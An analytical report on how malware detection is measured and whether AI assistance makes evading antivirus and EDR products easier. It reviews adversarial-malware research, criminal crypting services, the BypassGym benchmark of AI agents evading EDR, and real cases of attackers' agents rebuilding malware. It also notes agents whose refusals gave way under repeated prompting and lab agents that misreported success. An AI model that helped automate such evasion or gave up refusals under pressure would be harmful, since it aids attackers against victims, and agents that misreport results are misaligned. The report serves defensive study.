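Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so a useful report has to describe the test conditions. According to AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2016), the laboratory tested 23 home products during July and August 2016, using their default settings and latest public versions. It let the products download updates and consult their makers' online services. These conditions differ from those in the Oak Ridge tests.

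Two customers may run the same product with very different settings, so its name does not fully identify what was tested. Prinos and Brush note that Microsoft's EDR has more than 100 basic settings. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be over 10³⁰ combinations. Vendors can also change their settings to improve their scores in MITRE's evaluations, and the public results do not disclose the specific changes.

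Earlier tests can also affect later ones. When Prinos and Brush ran repeated simulated attacks, old alerts accumulated until the EDR product rated the computers as high-risk and began shutting down new attacks almost immediately. The researchers had to clear the alerts between runs. Otherwise, the product would have appeared to improve from one run to the next even if the attacks stayed the same. A report should therefore state how the testers reset the system and the date of each test.

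Testers should also report whether they ran each file, whether the malware then worked, and when the detector responded. Flagging a program before it starts is more useful than flagging it after it has stolen a password. The network detector that caught 79% of the malware in *AI ATAC 1* could not immediately isolate a file on the user's computer, and in an earlier experiment it took a median of more than four minutes to raise an alert. *AI ATAC 1* also recorded whether each product responded before or after the file ran, which a single detection rate would not show.

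Testers should also explain their choice of malware, including its age, its file types and how they confirmed that it was malicious. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues describe one attempt to standardise this choice, a shared list that the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, set up in 2013 so that laboratories could test products against threats then in circulation. Such a list makes tests more realistic for ordinary users, but it cannot supply the baseline of previously unseen programs that a study of AI-written malware needs.

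Finally, a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the proportion of files that are harmless. For one classifier in *AI ATAC 1*, more than 99% of alerts were correct, but half the test files were malicious. Bridges and colleagues estimate that a real computer handles about 50,000 files in a year, of which 1.16% are malware. With that mix, the same classifier would catch about 260 of 580 malicious files and raise about 190 false alarms, so more than four in ten of its alerts would be wrong. Researchers testing AI-written malware should therefore also scan new, harmless programs, because a detector that flags every unfamiliar file would catch all the AI-written malware but raise too many false alarms for most people to use.

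## How cheaply could detectors be evaded before AI assistance?

Malware authors were getting past antivirus software long before language models could help them. AI therefore helps them evade detection only if it works better, costs less or requires less skill than the older methods. Academic researchers have measured how well automated evasion worked and how much computing it took. Court records and police statements show what criminals paid for it.

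### Attacks on trained classifiers

In security, an attacker can choose the files that a trained classifier has to label. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) explains that the usual accuracy tests are therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier withstands attack. Someone who knows how a classifier works internally can calculate which small changes to the input would most reduce its malware score, make them, and repeat the process. Researchers call malware altered to fool a classifier "adversarial malware".

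Much of the research has attacked the same two detectors, both free to download. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. EMBER, published in 2018, converts a file into 2,381 numbers that describe features such as its size, then uses decision trees to classify it. Researchers usually report an evasion rate, the share of malicious files that a detector caught before they were modified but misses afterwards. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) lists two early attacks on MalConv with evasion rates of 60% and 99%. Both required full knowledge of the detector, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial product.

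Other attacks needed much less information. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues introduced Gym-malware, which learned by trial and error which edits were likely to get a file past a research classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) summarises its results. It succeeded with 10 to 24% of 200 test files, only about two percentage points better than random edits. When one collection of malware was tested against the commercial engines on VirusTotal, random edits worked better. They cut the median number of engines flagging a file from 54 to 16 out of 65, while Gym-malware's edits cut it to 26.

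Public competitions soon drew more people into the field. A 2020 contest invited researchers to build detectors and to attack them. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the winning defence, which relied on diversification rather than a single classifier. Competitors in 2019 and 2020 published how they had evaded the classifiers. One of them was Botacin, who later ran the GPT-3 experiments. By the time language models could write useful code, a capable programmer could already read about successful attacks and download tools for carrying them out.

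### Fooling the classifier with a program that still runs

MalGAN, a 2017 attack by Hu and Tan, evaded several simple classifiers almost perfectly without producing any malware. It altered the list of features that a classifier receives, and Hu and Tan gave no method for turning the altered list back into a program.

*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a 2021 survey, calls this a feature-space attack. A detector converts a program into numbers, which a classifier then judges. A feature-space attack looks for numbers close to the original program's that the classifier judges harmless. A problem-space attack changes the program itself, and the new program must still do what the original did while producing numbers that the classifier judges harmless.

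The problem-space attack is much harder because there is usually no way to run φ backwards. Many programs can produce the same feature values, and some combinations of values describe no possible program, just as no household of four can contain three adults and two children. Researchers can rule out the contradictions they know about, but *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that this does not guarantee that the altered features correspond to real malware.

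Editing a real program solves that problem, but the edits may break the program. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* compares 11 earlier attacks and finds that for seven of them, including the two early attacks on MalConv, nobody had tested whether the malware still worked.

The paper then tested several editing tools. It applied one edit at a time to 100 harmless programs, ran each edited program repeatedly in a sandbox and compared its behaviour with the original's. Malware would have made the test less reliable, because some of it behaves differently when it detects a sandbox. Five of Gym-malware's 11 edits left fewer than 25 programs working as before, and the worst left only four. The paper's own tool, AMG, was much safer, leaving between 66 and 100 programs working as before after each edit.

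Damage also accumulates when a tool makes several edits to one file. If each edit leaves 90% of programs intact and the failures are independent, only about 35% still work after ten edits. An evasion rate may include the broken files as successes, so a modest rate among programs confirmed to still run can be stronger evidence than a near-perfect rate among files that nobody ran.

### Queries, file size and time

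Researchers measure how difficult evasion is mainly by queries, file growth and time. A query is one submission of a file to the detector, and a security company may block someone who makes too many. Files grow because the simplest way to hide something is often to surround it with other material, but a file that grows too large is no longer useful. VirusTotal rejected some of the files that AMG produced for Košťál and Jureček, a few of which were larger than a gigabyte.

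*From Large Language Models to Adversarial Malware*, which He, Yan and colleagues presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA in June 2025, gives the most direct comparison of the effort involved. They ran ten older methods against MalConv on 2,036 malicious files. Each method used between about 22,000 and 74,000 queries, or 11 to 36 per file, and evasion rates ranged from 41% to 99%. One method enlarged the average file by only 12%, while another made it almost five times as large. Some methods also broke many of the files they changed. One had an evasion rate of 50%, but only 27% of its files still worked.

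Time per file varied even more. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) found that Gym-malware took 5.73 seconds on average to produce a file. Its average evasion rate against selected antivirus products was 44%, and combining the tool with itself raised this to 58%. Many of Gym-malware's edits tend to break programs, so the share of files a criminal could have used was probably lower. Other attacks took far more computing. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) allowed up to three hours per file, and against one classifier its software still finished processing only 34% of the malicious files. According to He and colleagues, the creators of another tool, MAB-Malware, used 20 servers.

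These units don't include the work of getting the tools to run. Košťál and Jureček used five tools, and only one ran without changes. The others depended on outdated software, and some had bugs or froze. For one tool, the researchers had to replace a component and retrain the system that chose the edits. Before AI assistance, a skilled programmer could have done this work, but most novices could not.

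### A language model as a search guide

He et al. ran the ten older methods for comparison with their own, which already used AI. Their language model guided the search by repeatedly choosing the next edit from a fixed list of seven, based partly on how earlier choices had changed the detector's score. It did not write or rewrite any malware itself.

This method evaded MalConv with 98.62% of the files, all of which still worked. It used 8,808 queries, about four per file, and enlarged the average file by 46%. One older method had a slightly higher evasion rate, 99.22%, but 3% of its files stopped working. The AI-guided search therefore had little room to improve on the best older evasion rate. Its main advantage was needing 60% fewer queries than the older method that used the fewest.

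Even that reduction may have little to do with the language model. In a smaller test on 200 files, 43.5% got past MalConv with a query limit of one, and 94% did with a limit of three. Random choices from the same list of edits might have beaten such a weak target almost as quickly. The paper doesn't test this, but random choices did nearly as well as learned ones in the Gym-malware experiment.

The experiment by He and colleagues does not show that people with minimal technical expertise can generate malware that evades static detection, although the paper concludes that they can. No such people took part, the method starts with existing malware, and the researchers built the software that turned the model's choices into edited files.

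The researchers also tested commercial detectors by submitting 500 of the files that had fooled MalConv to VirusTotal, where 12 antivirus engines missed an average of 89.92% of them. The worst engine missed all of them and the best missed about 80%. The small drop from 98.62% may not hold across the market, because the researchers chose engines whose makers said they used machine learning for static detection and left out products that rely on behavioural detection. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 500 files these engines caught before the edits. Ordinary detectors miss a good deal of unaltered malware, so the edits may not account for all of the 89.92%.

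### Do laboratory attacks work on commercial products?

Other researchers have found a much larger drop. Salman and colleagues argue that malware altered to beat one classifier is a limited threat, because real systems rarely rely on a single detector. In their main experiment, they altered malicious files to fool the classifier MalConv, which cut its detection rate from 80% to 38%. The detection rate of a second classifier, which used different features, fell only from 77% to 74%. The rate of a third detector, which looked for similarities to known files, fell from 100% to 97%.

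They also tried a majority vote, in which a file counts as malicious if at least two of the three detectors flag it. On the files usable in every comparison, the vote caught 94% of the original malware and 76% of the malware altered to fool MalConv, compared with 40% of the altered malware for MalConv alone. Heavier editing might have fooled more detectors, but Salman and colleagues found that it also leaves traces that a classifier can learn to recognise.

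Košťál and Jureček ran a much larger experiment, using their five tools to produce nearly 78,000 altered files from two collections of malware. Of the files that EMBER had originally caught, 98% in the first collection and 92% in the second got past it after being altered. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they checked on VirusTotal resisted well, although some less prominent engines were highly vulnerable. EMBER was also a weak detector. It caught only 42% of the first collection before any changes, while a successor published in 2025 caught 98%. The tools succeeded much less often against the successor. Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still worked.

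*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) suggests that transfer is poor because attacks that refine a file over many steps can fit one classifier so closely that they fail on another. In the paper's tests, a simpler method transferred better, though only to another research classifier. Louthánová and colleagues describe an exception to poor transfer, a 2019 tool whose altered files also fooled other detectors in 82% of cases.

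More importantly, attackers can develop malware against the product they want to evade, so they don't have to rely on transfer. Several research teams have done this, with much better results than AMG achieved by transfer. Quertier and colleagues attacked a commercial product that they did not name, and the researchers who built a tool called MalwareTotal attacked two leading ones.

| Attack | Evasion rate on research classifiers | Evasion rate on commercial products | Developed against the commercial products? |
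|---|---|---|---|
| AMG | 54% (EMBER) | 2% on average | No |
| He and colleagues | 99% (MalConv) | 90% on average, 12 selected engines | No |
| MAB-Malware | 74% (EMBER), 98% (MalConv) | 32–48% | Yes |
| Quertier and colleagues | 80% (EMBER), 100% (MalConv) | 70%, one product | Yes |
| MalwareTotal | 99% (EMBER) | 93% and 99%, two products | Yes |

The tests used different files and products, so only large differences between their results are informative. The two strongest commercial results are not fully independent, because Shuai He is the first author of both papers. AMG's 2% also understates how well transfer could work, because random edits with the same tool evaded detection about 12% of the time.

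The evidence supports the objection where researchers beat one research classifier and assume that commercial products would fail too. It does not show that commercial products' static detection was hard to evade for someone who could test against those products.

Behavioural detection is a better reason for doubt, because these attacks change how a file looks but not what the program does. However, extra layers of detection help less when one depends on another. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that a widely used service's malware classifier depended partly on a single neural network, which a transferred attack could mislead.

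### The market in concealment

Criminals could test malware against many commercial antivirus products without buying any of them, because other criminals sold private scanning. These counter-antivirus services worked like VirusTotal but kept the files secret. Many sellers also offered "crypting", which *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas) defines as using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect. A customer could disguise a program, test it privately and try again if too many products flagged it.

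The best-documented testing service is Scan4you, which operated from at least 2009 until 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, it had at least thousands of users at its height. Unlike legitimate scanners, it promised not to share their files with antivirus companies. One customer tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's customers. Another helped develop Citadel, a program that infected more than 11 million computers, and built Scan4you's tests into the Citadel toolkit. The court put the losses from attacks that the service assisted at $20.5 billion, but that figure does not show how much of the harm would have occurred without it.

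Software for disguising malware was cheap. A man from Essex pleaded guilty to selling it and to running a testing site for hackers, according to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers*. IBTimes UK reported that his basic product cost about £5 a month and a lifetime licence for the advanced one about £60. Between 2011 and 2015 he took £32,000 in more than 800 PayPal payments, an average of at most £40 each, plus an unknown amount in other forms. SecurityWeek reported that his testing site, which opened in February 2015 and closed later that year, claimed to have run 1.2 million scans. He received a two-year sentence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AV Evasion Mastermind Gets Two Years*.

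Romanian police arrested two people in November 2020 over a similar business. Europol's *Romanian duo arrested for running malware encryption service to bypass antivirus software* states that more than 1,560 criminals had bought the pair's services for disguising malware, which had been on sale since 2010. Customers paid $40 to $300 to have malware disguised and $7 to $40 to have it tested, and the sellers provided regular updates and customer support. The Romanian police identified about 3,000 malicious files that had gone through these services, according to the security company Duo.

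In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four more websites. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that such services cost $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wanted. The FBI linked one of the sites to the criminals behind the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations across 29 of its field offices. Dutch police called crypting services an "essential step in deploying malware".

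A novice who already had a malicious program could therefore buy help with concealing it, including technical support, for less than the price of many video games. That purchase is the baseline for measuring how much AI helps such a person evade detection. The reduction in queries that He and colleagues achieved also looks less valuable given that a service sold private tests for a few dollars.

These prices do not show how well the disguises worked, because none of the police and court statements gives the share of disguised programs that evaded a particular product or how long they went undetected. The sellers' regular updates suggest that a disguise soon stopped working, in which case customers had to keep paying. Buyers also took a legal risk. In the 2025 case, investigators made undercover purchases and used email addresses and other data to connect the websites to ransomware groups.

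It is unclear how much the police operations raised the cost of evasion. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* reports that the largest remaining competitor did not grow considerably after Scan4You closed, and infers that most customers had stopped using such services altogether. But Trend Micro could observe only checks of web addresses, not of files, so it may have missed customers who moved elsewhere. The websites seized in 2025 had served criminals for more than a decade, so they had stayed open through the closures in Britain, the United States and Romania.

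## Does AI make evasion easier?

Before AI could help, criminals could buy private scans and disguises cheaply, but somebody had to change the program each time detectors caught up. AI could take over that work. People who say that AI makes evasion easier may mean that AI-written programs get past detectors at the first attempt, that AI can revise a program after a detector catches it, or that AI makes it cheap to keep revising without people. Most academic experiments scanned freshly written files, so they tested only the first attempt. An attacker who can check a program and try again cares more about cheap, repeated revision.

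### Small models against real security products

The most direct evidence comes from *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that its creators believe is the first to measure how well AI agents evade real EDR products. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, and an agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using software tools. Each agent received a ready-made malicious component that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. The agent had to build a program that ran this component on a Windows computer without the EDR product blocking or stopping it.

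The program first had to work on an unprotected computer. It then ran on a protected one for about 80 seconds, and the researchers' system then checked whether an attacker could send commands and transfer files. These checks prevented broken programs from being counted as evasion, an error that may have affected many earlier studies.

The researchers chose five small models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the Chinese models GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. They tested each model once with each of three malicious components against each of six EDR products, for 90 runs in total. An agent had up to ten rounds per run. In each round it could repair a program that failed on the unprotected computer, submit it to the protected one, and receive a report on which checks the program had failed.

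The agents succeeded in 71 of the 90 runs, or 79%. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash did best, with 17 successes in 18 runs, and Qwen3.7 Plus did worst, with 10. When the researchers submitted the malicious components in their standard form, without using an agent, only 3 of 18 tests succeeded. The agents therefore did far better than no disguise, but the experiment does not show whether they are better than the methods criminals already had, because it included no human programmers or paid disguising services.

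In 58 runs (64%), the first program that the agent submitted to the protected computer succeeded. This is good evidence that even small models can often get past an EDR product's blocking at the first attempt. However, the agent might already have fixed errors on the unprotected computer, and it had a package of expert knowledge about evasion that the researchers had compiled from public sources.

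To find out how much this knowledge mattered, Yuan and colleagues repeated the test without it, using two of the most successful models. They also varied what the agents learned after a failed submission.

| Conditions | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, successes in 18 runs | GLM-5.3 Flash, successes in 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge, first submission only | 14 | 14 |
| Expert knowledge, up to ten rounds, pass-or-fail verdict | 14 | 14 |
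| Expert knowledge, up to ten rounds, report on failed checks | 17 | 15 |
| No expert knowledge, up to ten rounds, report on failed checks | 13 | 9 |

Removing the expert knowledge cut the two models' combined successes from 32 to 22 out of 36 runs. Some of the 79% success rate is therefore due to the specialists who chose and organised that knowledge. Without it, the models still succeeded in 61% of runs, using what they had learned in training and anything they could find by searching. The stronger model needed the expert knowledge less, so this knowledge may matter less as models improve.

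The tests did not include the largest models, and GPT-6 Astra's middling score on Irregular's undisclosed evasion exercises is weak evidence of how they would perform.

BypassGym's definition of success also favors the attacker, because a program passed even if the EDR product flagged it, as long as the product did not stop it. Yuan and colleagues ignored alerts because products do not report them consistently and an attacker may not care about an alert if the malware keeps working. That is reasonable for a home computer that nobody monitors, but in a company with security staff, an alert could lead someone to disconnect the computer an hour later, long after the test had ended. The 79% is the share of runs in which an attacker gained working control of a computer. The share in which the attacker would have gone unnoticed could be much lower.

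### How much revision helped

The first submission failed in 32 runs, and 13 of those runs succeeded later. AI agents can therefore sometimes revise a program successfully after an EDR product stops it.

Agents that were told only whether they had passed or failed did no better in up to ten rounds than other agents did with their first submission. A report on the failed checks seemed to help, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 14 and 17 successes in 18 runs could easily be due to chance, and the difference between 14 and 15 even more so.

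Revision also broke some programs. In 17 of the 90 runs, a program that had worked on the unprotected computer failed on the protected one, and the agent's next version no longer worked even without protection. This happened 26 times across those runs. Older automated tools also often broke the malware they edited, but these agents could test the result and try to fix it.

Successful runs with a full report took DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash 16 minutes on average and GLM-5.3 Flash 31 minutes, with no person revising the program. But the researchers had first built a system that restored clean computers, ran each program and returned the results. An attacker would need something similar, along with copies of the security products. Building it takes skill and money, but most of that is needed only once, and each further attempt then costs little.

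A test that records only whether a model succeeded can miss large differences in how many repairs it needed. The researchers ran GLM-5.3 Flash in three agent programs, the software that connects a model to its tools. It succeeded in 15 of 18 runs with each program, but it needed 212 repairs on the unprotected computer with one, 34 with another and 11 with the third.

Refusals made little difference overall. Agents refused to continue 135 times, but in only four runs. GPT-6 Luna refused 97 times in a single run, which failed. GLM-5.3 Flash refused 35 times in one run and then succeeded. A model that usually refuses may therefore offer little protection against an automated system that keeps asking, and Yuan and colleagues recommend that developers test whether models keep refusing over repeated attempts.

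### Why a verdict loses its value when attackers can optimise against it

An attacker can also use a detector's verdicts to train the model itself. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* (2025) reports that in 2025 Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank spent about three months and up to $1,600 training a small model on the verdicts of Microsoft's EDR product. The model got past the product about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% or less for general models.

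In *Training Specialist Models*, the summary of a conference talk about the work, Avery wrote that "you get what you optimize for." This also applies to antivirus verdicts. Detectors look for features that are common in malware and rare in harmless software. If someone repeatedly changes a program to get a better verdict, those features can disappear while the harm remains. The verdict then mainly reflects how much effort went into changing the program.

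Even without any training, an attacker can benefit from choosing among many attempts. At a success rate of 8%, someone who makes 36 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1%, reaching the same chance takes about 300 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat its mistakes, but the calculation shows why a low success rate offers little protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If the attacker releases only the successes, the antivirus product will catch none of them on the day of release, however many failures it caught during testing.

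Training a model against a detector makes its later attempts more likely to evade it. Researchers who scan an ordinary model's output therefore learn little about what the same model would write after such training.

Other kinds of detector have the same problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates systems that look for prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. It describes its detection rates as upper bounds, because the test attacks were fixed and an attacker who knew the detector could lower every rate. It also advises checking whether a detector was trained on the benchmark used to test it, because that can inflate its results.

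Optimisation needs a large supply of verdicts and, like the older attacks, may not work against other products or behavioural detection. Testing against a live security product can also reveal the attacker to the company that makes it, as happened to one criminal group in 2026.

### A Russian espionage group that automated rebuilding

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the clearest account of attackers using such a cycle in real operations. It describes a group that the company calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

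According to Anthropic, the group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware. The group had designed them to continue until the malware went undetected and was ready to use against victims. People still chose each target.

Spies have long replaced their tools once defenders learned to recognise them. Each replacement used to take skilled labour, so attackers lost time and money whenever a tool was detected. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted that burden back to defenders, and that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detection faster than defenders can develop and deploy it.

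Anthropic describes how the system was meant to work, but does not say how many times the agents rebuilt a program, how long a rebuild took, how often the new version escaped detection, or how quickly security companies responded. The amount of human supervision is also unclear, because one passage describes agents rebuilding malware autonomously and another describes the group using Claude, Anthropic's model, to modify what security products had flagged. The case is good evidence that a skilled group found automated rebuilding worth setting up, but it does little to show that the rebuilding outpaced the defenders.

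Anthropic warns that AI threatens defenders' ability to make attackers' work harder through static detection alone. The warning does not extend to products that monitor behaviour or to staff who investigate alerts. Because the group was already capable, its success would not show that a novice could do the same.

Microsoft (2026) partly supports Anthropic's account with evidence from the victims' side. Its July report covers a campaign that Anthropic identifies as part of the same activity. Microsoft saw the attackers use AI in a significant portion of their operations and rapidly change one of their main malicious programs. It did not report a system that rebuilt malware automatically, so its findings support the claims about AI use and speed better than the claim about autonomy. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so the two accounts are not fully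 independent.

### A criminal laboratory that still needed people

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a criminal case from May 2026. The security company found a laboratory where an attacker was developing malware and testing it against EDR products, including Sophos' own. The laboratory resembled BypassGym, with separate virtual machines for different products and an unprotected one for comparison. Sophos tracks the activity as STAC6994.

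About a dozen AI agents worked in the laboratory. One set rules for the others, which tested programs, wrote documentation and prepared the computers. The agents also had instructions to read published security research and turn it into experiments. The attacker produced nearly 80 components to test more than 70 ways of avoiding detection.

People remained in charge of the work, which Sophos found followed a structured cycle of building, testing and improving, with human review. AI mainly coordinated the work and supported the experiments. Sophos' July report, *AI Security 2026* (2026), adds that there was no evidence of AI in the malware the attacker deployed.

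The human review may have been necessary. The agents first reported that most attempts failed and then, after several rounds of changes, that almost all succeeded. The laboratory's records did not necessarily support this, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. An attacker who trusted the agents' reports might have released malware that security products would catch. BypassGym avoided this problem by having separate software check every result, and anyone who wants to run the cycle without people needs a similar check.

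The most important claim about the case is Sophos's statement that the agents turned weeks of manual work into days. This is the security company's informed estimate of how long a human developer would have needed. It did not compare the agents with people doing the same work. The estimate is plausible because much of the work was repetitive testing, which agents can do overnight. If it is right, the attacker saved time that a scan of the finished malware would not show.

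Sophos discovered the laboratory after an unusual computer appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts about malicious files. The attacker needed verdicts from a real product, and getting them sent evidence to the product's maker. The alerts may have come from early versions that failed, so they do not disprove the agents' later claims of success. But BypassGym would have counted a program that only set off an alert as a success, whereas here alerts led investigators to the whole operation.

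Sophos later confirmed that the operator deployed ransomware and stole data after the discovery, so the laboratory belonged to a criminal rather than a hobbyist or a legitimate security tester.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Anthropic and Sophos both described their own cases, and outsiders cannot check most of the underlying records. Both companies also benefit from their accounts, because Anthropic can present itself as vigilant and its models as powerful, and Sophos sells protection against the kind of attacker it describes.

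Sophos changed its emphasis as it publicised the case. In the subtitle of its technical article, it said that "humans drove the workflow". When promoting the July report, Sophos (2026) described the attacker as "actively using AI to drive their operations". Both descriptions are defensible, but the technical article is the better guide to who made the decisions.

In an earlier case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used Claude to carry out attacks with little human involvement. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some security experts thought the company had played down the human role. Their criticism does not apply directly to GTG-20006, but it is a reason to treat the word "autonomously" with care when the supporting records are private.

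On the other hand, both companies disclosed things that could embarrass them. Anthropic reported that spies had used its product, and Sophos reported that a criminal had worked hard to defeat its own. Both also included details that weaken the more dramatic interpretation, such as Anthropic's "at least in theory" and Sophos' doubts about the agents' success. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that security experts had largely applauded Anthropic's account. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, pointed out that the public knew about the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated and disclosed it. He warned that companies will stop sharing such cases unless they have incentives to share them or the law requires it.

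The two cases cannot show how common automated rebuilding is. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and Martin notes that it gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. However, Anthropic's separate study of 832 banned accounts covers many more attackers. Sophos could examine the laboratory only because the attacker left it on a device the company could inspect. AI assistance usually leaves no trace in security data, so Sophos thinks attacks involving AI are probably more common than any security company can prove.

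Whether attackers can outpace defenders depends on how long a detector takes to recognise new malware and how long an attacker then takes to replace it. In BypassGym, Yuan and colleagues retested their 71 successful programs one to four weeks later, after giving the EDR products a day to update, and 62 (87%) still worked. An agent that needs half an hour to write a replacement would easily keep up with defenders that slow. But these programs had never left the laboratory, so no victim had reported them and security companies had little reason to study them. Malware in a real campaign attracts more attention and may be detected much sooner. Neither Anthropic nor Sophos has published how long the rebuilt malware in its case went undetected, or how quickly the agents replaced it.

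## What do malware samples and misuse records from real attacks show?

Beyond individual cases such as GTG-20006, security companies can count the AI-linked malware in their collections, and AI companies can count what banned users asked for. Counts from two security companies seem to conflict. One found that AI-linked malware rarely reached its customers and that its products blocked the malware that did. The other found that signature-based antivirus products missed more than a third of the files it collected.

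### Two counts of AI-linked malware

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security software company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 files. The team took the files from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own analysis service, then searched for them in records from customers' computers. It found 12 (3%), all of which had set off alerts. Unit 42 says the company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. Most of the other 393 files were researchers' demonstrations, files for testing defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect the money.

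Arctic Wolf, another security company, found 22,331 files with signs of AI involvement in several malware collections. It linked only 1.4% of them, about 310, to known attackers or targeted attacks.

| | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 405 | 22,331 |
| Reason for including a file | Any link to AI, even just a brand name | Signs of AI in the code |
| What the company checked | Whether the file appeared on customers' computers | How many signature-based products flagged it when collected |
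| Period | December 2024 to June 2025 (customers' computers) | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Main result | 12 files appeared, and all set off alerts | 39% had no detections, and 16% had 40 or more |

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a public collection holds 1,000 AI-written programs, and signatures miss 390 of them. Only 30 of the programs reach one company's customers, and its product blocks all 30, some because of how they behave. That company could truthfully report that it blocked everything, and another could truthfully report that signatures missed 39%.

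A security product can stop malware that a file scan would miss. One of Unit 42's 12 files was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. A publisher's digital signature made it look legitimate to static detection, but behavioural detection and a sandbox test identified it as malware.

### Is 3% a low figure?

*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reported findings from Unit 42. Those findings can't support the headline's claim that AI has not raised malware's success rate, because Unit 42 made no comparison with ordinary malware.

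An older study suggests that most ordinary malware in public collections never reaches a given company's customers either. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared files on VirusTotal with records from tens of millions of Windows computers that ran one company's antivirus product. In about a month in late 2021, VirusTotal handled 14.8 million files that at least four engines flagged, while the product raised alerts on 1.9 million files. Even if all of those were also on VirusTotal, they would make up only 13% of the flagged files there. This is only a rough comparison for the 3% figure, because the companies, periods and file types differ, but 3% is not obviously low for a collection that includes so many researchers' demonstrations.

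Unit 42's method could also miss real attacks. Unit 42 searched for each file by its exact digital fingerprint, which changes if even one byte changes. Each time an attacker rebuilds a program, as GTG-20006 did, the program gets a new fingerprint. Most of the 12 files were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research groups believe its author wrote partly with AI. (Unit 42 counts seven versions in its text but lists eight files.) The author built seven versions in six days in January 2025. If another version reached a customer before any researcher had collected it, the search would have missed it.

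The records from customers' computers also end 14 months before Unit 42 published its study, so they cover none of the attacks in the previous section. Attackers' use of AI has changed since then. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google had found attackers using an AI system that exploited already-patched software flaws without human input.

### Attackers who hide their use of AI

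Researchers can count AI-written malware only if they recognise it. Arctic Wolf used rules that look for traces of AI in code. The rule that looked for emoji in scripts produced the most matches, 30% of all matches. Another looked for files with more comments than code.

Such traces are easy to lose. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security explains in Zorz (2026), *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that compiling a program removes its comments. She also cautions that code with such traces does not always come from AI. Arctic Wolf's rules can therefore miss AI-written programs and match human-written ones.

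AI use is much easier to count when attackers are careless about hiding it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack in which someone logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script to map the victim's network. The security company Huntress concluded that AI had written the script, partly because it contained a leftover placeholder and produced excessively colourful output. The script's title also included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Without those traces, the script would have worked just as well, but Huntress might never have attributed it to AI.

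Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* shows the same problem in customer cases from the year ending in June 2026. Staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, and a review confirmed 34. Analysts then added four from their own investigations. Of these 38 cases, 35 involved abuse of AI brands or products, such as fake installers for Claude. Attackers used AI as a tool in at most three, all of which analysts had added, so the tags had identified only cases in which AI was the bait or the target.

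In the clearest of the three cases, Sophos found the malware's source code in a public repository. The repository's change history showed that Claude had worked on the program alongside a person. Sophos could prove AI's role only because the attacker had left the development records public.

Arctic Wolf's monthly counts are also hard to interpret. The company links a surge in AI-assisted malware to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It counted 155 files that February and 1,441 in March, but gives no figures from before the release. The count peaked at 2,454 in August and was back down to 1,321 by February 2026, although AI had improved greatly. Malware authors might have stopped increasing their use of AI, or they might have become better at removing traces of it.

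### What a security company can't see

A company cannot easily count the malware that its own product missed. Unit 42's result of 12 alerts for 12 files is still informative because Unit 42 searched records of files on customers' computers as well as records of alerts, so it could have found a listed file that had set off no alert. But it could not have found malware missing from its list, or anything on a computer without its software.

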